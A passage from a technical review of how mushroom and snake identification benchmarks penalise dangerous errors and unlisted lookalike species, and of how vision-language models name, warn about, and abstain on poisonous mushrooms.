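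Tan and colleagues matched their system more closely to the benchmark's penalties. They merged the 49 poisonous training species into a single class, leaving 1,555 edible classes and one poisonous one. The system calls a mushroom poisonous whenever it gives that class a probability above 1%, and a second network then identifies the poisonous species.

They also built the price into training. Their marginal expected loss is

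Σ p_c × cost(c, truth),

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. The cost is 100 for a poisonous mushroom called edible and 10 for the reverse. Confusing two species within the same group costs 5, so that the network still has a reason to learn the right name. A network that gives 10% to an edible species when the mushroom is poisonous incurs a loss of 10 from that mistake, compared with 1 for the opposite mistake.

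On the validation data, adding this training loss cut the poison loss from 0.483 to 0.287, and adding the 1% threshold cut it to 0.123. The naming loss rose from 0.365 to 0.395. These and the re-ranking experiments show that penalizing dangerous errors more heavily makes systems safer on poisonous species they have learned, but modestly reduces how often they give the correct name.

Some other improvements did not depend on a heavier penalty for poisonous mistakes. Wolf and colleagues also trained their network to name the genus, which lowered the poison loss from 0.220 to 0.181. They think this worked because most genera contain only edible species. In a later version of the system, adding the date, country, habitat and substrate lowered the poison loss from 0.068 to 0.051 and the naming loss from 0.378 to 0.329. That result supports people who object to identifying mushrooms from a photograph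 alone.

### How the score counts "unknown"

The poison loss treats every answer as either poisonous or edible, but the contest's definition does not specify which applies to "unknown". Both Wolf and colleagues and Etheredge report that it counts as edible, and Etheredge's results support this. In one experiment, his system replaced many edible answers with "unknown", which cut the naming loss from 0.386 to 0.281 but left the poison loss unchanged at 0.2042.

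"Unknown" is also the label for the truth whenever a mushroom belongs to an unlisted species. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy-guided Open-set Fine-grained Fungi Recognition*, who won the 2023 contest, explain that all such species share one label and that the poison score concerns only known categories. Wolf and colleagues describe the 2024 score the same way. The poison loss for each combination is therefore:

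| Truth | System names an edible species | System names a poisonous species | System answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed edible species | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Listed poisonous species | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Unlisted edible species | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unlisted poisonous species | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so the penalty for dangerous mistakes does not apply to poisonous species outside the list. Suppose a system calls a death cap edible. If the death cap is on the list, the combined loss is 101, which is 1 for the wrong name and 100 for the danger. If it is not on the list, the loss is 1, the same as for confusing two edible species. Calling the unlisted death cap poisonous raises the loss to 2, although that answer would protect the forager.

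The organizers do not report how many of the 649 unlisted species are poisonous. If the share were the same as in training, 49 in 1,604, about 20 would be. A system could label every specimen of those 20 species edible and still have a perfect poison loss.

The penalty also discourages refusal where refusal would be safest. If an app answered "unknown" to every mushroom, nobody who followed its advice would be poisoned. But because 2.5% of observations are poisonous, its poison loss would be 2.5, worse than that of any team in 2024. Calling every mushroom poisonous would give a loss of less than 1. The contest also has no separate answer for a mushroom that is too blurred to identify. If the species is on the list, "unknown" is as wrong as any other wrong name.

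#### Rejecting unlisted species made the poison loss worse

As teams got better at rejecting unlisted species, they also rejected more of the listed poisonous ones, and each of those mistakes carried a penalty of 100. The table shows what happened when three teams added or improved rejection. The tests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Team | Change | Naming loss | Poison loss |
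|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Entropy instead of the maximum logit | 0.338 → 0.210 | 0.190 → 0.254 |
| Tan and colleagues | Entropy rejection added | 0.431 → 0.365 | 0.323 → 0.483 |
| Etheredge | OpenGAN variant added | 0.379 → 0.229 | 0.181 → 0.444 |

Entropy rejection returns "unknown" when the probabilities are spread over too many species. An entropy of H is equivalent to a choice among e^H equally likely species. Tan and colleagues set the limit at 1.5, or about 4.5 species, and their system applies this limit before it checks for poison. If a mushroom has a 30% chance of being poisonous and four edible species share the other 70% equally, the system returns "unknown" and never applies its 1% poison threshold.

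Wolf and colleagues avoided this by using two entropy limits. If the top species is edible, the system answers "unknown" when the entropy exceeds 2.5, which is equivalent to about 12 equally likely species. If the top species is poisonous, the limit is 7, equivalent to about 1,100 equally likely species out of 1,604, so the system almost never replaces a poisonous species with "unknown". Etheredge's system ignores the rejection when the top species is poisonous. This brought his poison loss back down from 0.444 to 0.176, while the naming loss rose only from 0.229 to 0.246.

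Both rules are reasonable for a forager too, since "poisonous" is at least as strong a warning as "unknown". But they responded to how the contest scores "unknown", and neither helps when the network misclassifies an unlisted poisonous species as an edible one. Rejecting that species earns only the 1 point for a correct "unknown", the same as rejecting an unlisted edible species.

The 2023 contest had a fourth score that did penalize missing unlisted species. The penalty was 10 for identifying an unlisted species as a listed one, 0.1 for wrongly answering "unknown", and 1 for any other wrong name. The winner's loss was 1.9, and the other three teams' losses ranged from 2.94 to 3.68. About 30% of observations in the validation and public test data were of unlisted species. At that share, a system that always answered "unknown" would have had a loss of about 0.07, far better than the winner's.

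Picek and colleagues intended this score for biologists, who lose more by overlooking a new species than by checking a common one, and they note that no team optimized for every score. But its flaw is the opposite of the poison loss's. It penalizes refusing so lightly that the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of an unlisted species exceeds about 1%, even if the system is otherwise sure of the name. The 2024 contest dropped this score, and with it the only extra penalty for missing an unlisted species.

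### What OpenGAN learned from unlisted mushrooms

The contest also bears on whether developers need examples of what to reject. Its validation data included unlisted species, and the teams could train on them. Etheredge's method, a version of OpenGAN, does so in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the listed species.
2. Pass photographs of listed and unlisted mushrooms through it and keep the features it computes.
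3. Train a small second network, the discriminator, to tell the two sets of features apart. Meanwhile, a generator produces artificial features that supplement the unlisted examples.

The original OpenGAN apparently never learned to reject anything in this test. Etheredge switched to WGAN-GP, a more stable method of training the generator and discriminator against each other, and this version worked.

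He compared the discriminator with rejection by softmax confidence and by entropy, using the same three classifiers. Without rejection, the naming loss was 0.379. The best softmax threshold reduced it to 0.365, the best entropy threshold to 0.370, and the discriminator to 0.229. The classifiers had learned only the listed species, so their confidence was of little use for detecting unlisted ones. Most of the discriminator's advantage came from using examples of unlisted mushrooms.

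The number of examples also mattered. For one classifier, training the discriminator on about 2,000 unlisted photographs lowered the naming loss from 0.386 to 0.372, and training it on about 19,000 lowered the loss to 0.291.

Ren and colleagues instead used the unlisted mushrooms to train the classifier, with outlier exposure. Entropy rejection then gave the naming loss of 0.210 in the table above, so a score that works poorly on an ordinary classifier can work well on one trained on unlisted mushrooms. The choice of score still matters a great deal, since the maximum logit gave 0.338 on the same network.

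These results favor training on lookalikes, but they don't show how well the methods work on unseen ones. The validation and test mushrooms came mostly from the same Danish website, so some "unknown" species in the test had probably appeared in the validation data. For a team that trained on the validation data, those species were known lookalikes. The teams did not report separate results for test species that appeared in neither the training nor the validation data.

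Better general recognition also helped. Chiu and colleagues kept DINOv2 unchanged and trained small classifiers on its features and the metadata, with a small extra loss for confusing poisonous and edible species. They also trained on two thirds of the validation data. Their system had the lowest combined loss in the first table, although its poison loss was higher than those of the two teams that focused on it. They did not use re-ranking, which might have lowered their loss further. Their official entry, an earlier model, had a poison loss of 1.604, higher than if it had called every mushroom poisonous.

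Etheredge's formula for the poison part of the training loss gives the weight of 100 to edible mushrooms, the reverse of the contest's penalties. Adding this term still cut the poison loss from 0.418 to 0.307 in one test. Either the published formula contains an error, or training the network to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms helped even with the weights reversed.

### A lower price for venomous snakes

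SnakeCLEF, a sister contest, set a similar problem for snakes. *Overview of SnakeCLEF2022* (Picek, 2022) shows the harmless scarlet snake alongside a dangerous species it mimics. Location helps more with snakes than with most lookalikes, because only about 125 of the world's roughly 3,900 snake species live in any one place.

In 2023, SnakeCLEF introduced prices for venom. Confusing two harmless species cost 1. Calling a harmless snake venomous cost 2, as did confusing two venomous species, which could lead a doctor to the wrong antivenom. Calling a venomous snake harmless cost 5. The main score used the same weights:

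score = [F1 + (100 − P₁) + 2(100 − P₂) + 5(100 − P₃) + 2(100 − P₄)] / 11.

F1 measures how well the system identifies species, averaged so that rare species count as much as common ones. P₁ is the percentage of harmless snakes mistaken for another harmless species, and P₂ is the percentage mistaken for a venomous one. P₃ is the percentage of venomous snakes mistaken for a harmless species, and P₄ is the percentage mistaken for another venomous one.

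The winning team scored 91.31. If the missing 8.69 points all came from venomous snakes being called harmless, P₃ would be 8.69 × 11 / 5, or 19%. The real figure was lower because naming errors also reduce the score, but we cannot tell how much lower from a single average with a weight of 5.

The penalty for calling a venomous snake harmless is also low. Suppose a snake is either a particular harmless species or a particular venomous one, with a chance q of being venomous. Calling it harmless has an expected penalty of 5q, and calling it venomous has an expected penalty of 2(1 − q). The system should therefore call it harmless whenever q is below 2/7, or about 29%. Few people would pick up a snake with close to a 29% chance of being venomous. The formula also has no term for unlisted species, so it has the same gap as the mushroom contest.

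### Unlisted species in FungiTastic and FungiCLEF 2025

*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark from the same Danish website, comes closer to how unlisted species turn up in practice. It splits the records by date, so systems train on mushrooms found up to the end of 2021 and are tested on finds from 2023. A species is unknown if it has no examples in the training data.

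The open-set test has 50,084 observations, of which only about 1,700, or 3.4%, belong to its roughly 1,000 unknown species. In the 2023 contest data, the share of observations from unknown species was roughly 30%. False alarms matter more when that share is low. In the open-set test, a system that rejected every unknown mushroom and 5% of known ones would reject more known mushrooms than unknown ones.

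The main measure is AUROC. The benchmark also reports the share of unknown mushrooms rejected at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones, where random guessing would reject 5%. Neither measure considers whether a mushroom is poisonous. The supplement to *FungiTastic* (Picek, 2025) uses the same 100-to-1 weighting of poisonous to edible mistakes, but in a separate test. The best ordinary classifier in the supplement identified 75.3% of known mushrooms correctly, so mistakes are common among listed species too.

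FungiTastic has the information needed to combine the two tests, because nearly every observation has a toxicity label. A combined score could give a penalty of 100 whenever a system called a poisonous mushroom edible, whether or not the species was on the list, and a small penalty for refusing. But the dataset labels all inedible species as poisonous, so calling a merely unpalatable mushroom edible would be penalized as heavily as calling a death cap edible.

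In 2025, FungiCLEF dropped both the extra penalty for poisonous mistakes and the "unknown" answer. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) describes a contest on rare species, with one to four training observations each. The 74 teams were ranked by how often the right species appeared among a system's five best guesses, and Etheredge won with 78.9%. Under this scoring, a list of five guesses can count as correct when it contains one deadly species and four edible ones.

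The 2025 data can still help a developer judge how many examples of a rare lookalike are needed. A simple method used a BioCLIP encoder to compare each new mushroom with the average features of every species. Its top prediction was right 13% of the time for species with one training observation and 40% of the time for species with four.

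## Do general models that know thousands of species still miss the lookalike?

A chatbot that accepts photographs runs on a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together and can answer with any species name instead of choosing from a fixed list. Its training data covers much of the internet, where death caps appear in field guides, news stories and poison centers' warnings. The death cap is therefore a known lookalike for such a model, even if its developers never considered mushrooms. The same data includes descriptions of buried cups, spore prints and liver failure, so the model could in principle recognize the lookalike, take the danger into account and ask for a better photograph. If this works in practice, lookalikes outside the target classes are a problem only for older classifiers with a fixed list of species.

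Some results are encouraging. *Benchmarking multimodal large language models for medicinal plant identification* reports an accuracy of 90.5% for the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, and 85% for GPT-4o.

A model may still fail to recognize a species that was in its training data. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 open-weight models could name organisms from ten groups. Accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum, a very broad category, to 12% for the scientific name. Larger models did better mostly on the broad categories. On scientific names, the specialized encoder BioCLIP-2 scored 54%, compared with 27% for a general model. Part of that lead may exist because BioCLIP-2 was trained on the collection the photographs came from. The general models had at most 38 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

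Rare diseases cause similar trouble. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DermCase, a benchmark built from 6,354 published cases covering 2,101 skin conditions. The model gets images, the patient's history and test results, and has to name the disease without a list of options. The best of 22 models, MedGemma-27B, was right 26% of the time, and the worst 4%. The paper cites an accuracy of 72% for MedGemma on a test with 79 possible conditions, but DermCase is also harder because journals tend to publish unusual cases. Its two most frequent diagnoses are common skin cancers, so it tests difficult cases more than rare diseases.

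MedGemma-27B was better at listing possibilities. Its lists covered about 61% of the alternatives in the reference answers, on a measure that gives credit for similar diseases. A model can list many of the right alternatives and still choose the wrong diagnosis.

### A list of names closes the set again

Developers often give a vision-language model a list of candidate names. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that this makes the model closed-set again, however much it learned in training. They studied models such as CLIP, which turn the photograph and each name into lists of numbers and choose the name most similar to the photograph. Developers can change the candidate names without retraining the model, but it can't choose a name they left out.

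Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a death cap these invented similarity scores: 0.31 for "death cap", 0.29 for "field mushroom" and 0.22 for "chanterelle". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying the softmax, so with all three names listed, "death cap" gets 88% and "field mushroom" 12%. If the developer lists only the two edible species, "field mushroom" gets 99.9%, even though the model would still score "death cap" higher if that name were listed.

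Miller and colleagues showed six such models 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second round was wrong. They set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round. With the better confidence scores, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, which means the models accepted wrong answers for 53% to 69% of the photographs in the second round. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct kept at most 11% of the correct answers.

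When the researchers added names of related objects, the models became less accurate and worse at rejecting unknowns. Nonsense words such as "braxl" worked better, because a model could match an unfamiliar photograph to one of them instead of to a real name. With 2,500 nonsense words, the model ImageBind made less than half as many errors on photographs of objects whose names were missing from the list, but its accuracy on the other photographs fell from 77% to 68%. For some models, the nonsense words caught only errors that already had low confidence, so they might not catch a convincing lookalike.

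A developer could instead add the lookalikes of each target species. *CrypticBio* (Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren, 2025) provides data for this, with 166 million images of 67,000 species in 52,000 groups that people confuse. The groups come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify each other's photographs. Two species count as confusable if someone labels a photograph as one and the community changes it to the other. Manolache and colleagues also report that models tell such species apart considerably better when given the location of the photograph.

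With these groups, an app could add the death cap to its list whenever a user asks about one of the species people confuse it with. But the groups can include only mistakes that someone made and someone else corrected. The photographs also come from observations that passed review, usually by agreement among volunteers, so probably few of them leave the species in doubt.

### When none of the offered answers fits

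Unlike CLIP, a chatbot can reply that none of the names on a list fits, but prompts often discourage this. For example, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among others, tells models to choose one answer from a list and to reply with a single word or phrase.

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about videos to test whether models would detect that it was missing. The table shows how often four models did so under three kinds of prompt.

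| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Chose "none of the above" when offered | Answered "none" when told this was allowed | Objected without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 61% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 31% | 28% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75% | 21% | 23% | 2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 79% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

InternVL3 was the most accurate of the four models when the correct option was present and the worst at detecting when it was missing. On a second set of videos, most open models detected a missing answer less often when the questions were about timing. The wrong options for those questions were closer in meaning to the missing answer, so a list that offers a close lookalike may be the hardest to reject. Telling Qwen3-VL to check each option against the video raised its use of "none of the above" from 17% to 48%, but it still rejected the options unprompted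 only 4% of the time.

A forager may ask an even narrower question, such as "Is this a field mushroom?" If the photograph shows a death cap, the correct answer is no. The question doesn't mention death caps, so the model has to identify the death cap unprompted or detect a feature that no field mushroom has. A test by Rayeed and colleagues suggests how this can fail. They gave models pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same individual animal. The hardest pairs were different animals that looked alike and single animals that looked different in each photograph. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 models did worse than chance, as one would expect if they relied on overall resemblance. The failure rate may not carry over to mushrooms, because the researchers chose these pairs to defeat that strategy and because two animals of one species differ less than two species do.

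### The Quesma mushroom test

Quesma, a software firm, ran the most direct test of current models on mushrooms and published two rounds of results in 2026. It used 1,040 photographs of 55 species from FungiTastic, the Danish benchmark by Picek and colleagues. The species came from Poland's official list of mushrooms that may be sold and from Wikipedia's list of deadly ones. The prompt asked only for the five most likely Latin names, without giving a list to choose from or leaving room for a warning.

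The table gives results from Quesma's second round. The first score is how often the first name the model gave was correct, and the second is how often any of its five names was correct.

| Model | First name correct | Correct name among five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 63% |

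Neither score accounts for danger. In its first round, which mostly used earlier models, Quesma also counted how often the models mistook each species for an edible one.

| Poisonous species | Named correctly | Mistaken for an edible species | A common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller |
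| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling |

The two models best at naming in that round, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, gave an edible species' name to about 12% of poisonous mushrooms. If 5% of a forager's finds were poisonous and an app with this error rate approved every edible one, about 0.6% of the mushrooms it approved would be poisonous, twice the limit in the earlier foraging example. The winner of the 2023 FungiCLEF contest, trained on Danish mushrooms, mistook about 5% of poisonous mushrooms for edible species. The 12% and 5% error rates aren't strictly comparable, because Quesma chose mostly deadly species and used about the same number of photographs of each.

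One model, Muse Spark 1.2, rarely called a poisonous mushroom edible, but only because it often declined to guess.

Experts had verified the labels, and Quesma published its code and every answer, so it matters less that the firm is not a mycology laboratory. A bigger concern is that the photographs come from a public website, so some models may have been trained on them, which would inflate their scores.

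### Naming, warning, asking and refusing

For its second round, Quesma also showed nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species, asked "What mushroom is that?" and let them answer freely. A free answer can protect a forager by naming the poisonous species, warning against eating the mushroom, asking for more evidence or refusing to give a name.

The models were no better at naming the species than under the strict prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the correct species 64% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 17%. GPT-6 Astra fell from 54% to 32%, perhaps because it named a species less often.

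Quesma published the models' answers to three photographs, chosen as examples. One shows a death cap from above, with its stalk and cup hidden. Most of the nine models identified it as a brittlegill, a genus with many edible species. Only two mentioned the death cap, though all nine were presumably trained on text about the species.

Almost all the answers included a warning. In 3,240 answers, Quesma found only one error without a warning: Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim, which can be deadly, as a shiitake. The other seven published answers for that photograph also named an edible species, but each told the user not to rely on the identification to decide whether to eat the mushroom.

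These warnings may not help users tell whether a particular mushroom is poisonous. The free-form trial included only poisonous species, so it can't show whether the models warn less about edible ones. If the models attach the same warning to every mushroom, users can stay safe only by never eating anything the models identify, and there is little evidence on how many would do that. A developer can also remove the warnings with one sentence in the prompt, as Quesma did when it asked for only Latin names.

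#### Requests for more evidence

Requests for more evidence did depend on whether the model was right.

| Model | Asked for more evidence when right | Asked when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 81% |

Gemini's requests are informative, but a forager couldn't rely on an answer just because it came without one. If every answer that missed the species counts as wrong, about one in seven of Gemini's answers without a request was wrong. GPT-6 Astra made a request every time it was wrong, but also nearly every time it was right.

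A request for more evidence also has to be for something that would expose the lookalike. Some answers to the death cap photograph included a request to see the whole stalk and its base, which could reveal the cup. But four of the nine mentioned tasting as a way to identify the mushroom, and some of these described nibbling a tiny piece and spitting it out. Foragers do this to help tell brittlegill species apart, since some taste mild and others peppery. The answers that mentioned tasting were based on the assumption that the mushroom was a brittlegill. Tasting is the wrong test for a mushroom that might be a death cap, because the taste would not reveal the poison.

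#### Refusals

Researchers have measured refusal more carefully than the other behaviors, though mostly outside biology and on models older than those in Quesma's second round. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses simulated videos of moving objects in which a wall hides the outcome or the video ends before it happens. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) uses exam questions in science, engineering and medicine, altered so that the evidence no longer settles the answer. The table shows how often models declined to answer questions that had no supportable answer.

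| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt encouraging abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics videos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% |
| Physics videos | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 10% | 57% |
| Exam questions | GPT-5 | 5% | 37% |
| Exam questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 42% |

On the physics videos, Gemini's accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 72% when it was allowed to answer "I don't know", and it wrongly abstained on only 4% of them. Pramono and colleagues also found that the internal features of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, distinguished answerable videos from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of up to 91%, although the model seldom abstained. Part of the problem is therefore getting a model to abstain when its features already indicate that a question is unanswerable.

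The exam questions were harder. Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second copy of the model check each answer and reject weak ones. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 61% to 38%. Models tended to abstain when an image or text was missing, but to attempt an answer when the evidence was degraded or contradictory. A sharp photograph of a lookalike is probably even harder, because nothing in it seems to be missing.

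The closest academic test to a forager's situation uses birds. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) contains iNaturalist photographs that do not show enough to identify the species, because the picture is poor, the angle hides a key feature, or only the bird's call would distinguish it. It also contains clear photographs of 3,442 species. GPT-5 correctly identified the species in 10% of the clear photographs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13%.

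Lawrence and colleagues then measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the unanswerable photographs from the clear ones. On a scale where guessing gives 50%, the general models scored between 39% and 46%, and the best CLIP-like model scored 53%. Within a family of CLIP-like models, larger ones identified more birds but separated the photographs no better. Small changes in wording also had a large effect on abstention, with one model's rate typically ranging from 3% to 23% across 15 versions of the same question.

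The difficulty with these birds lies in the photograph, not in their being unlisted lookalikes. Still, the models' stated reasons for abstaining bear on whether a forager would be asked for the right evidence. When only the bird's call could have settled the species, the open models' stated reason for abstaining was almost always image quality or angle. The same mistake with a mushroom would lead to a request for a sharper picture of the cap when a spore print was needed.
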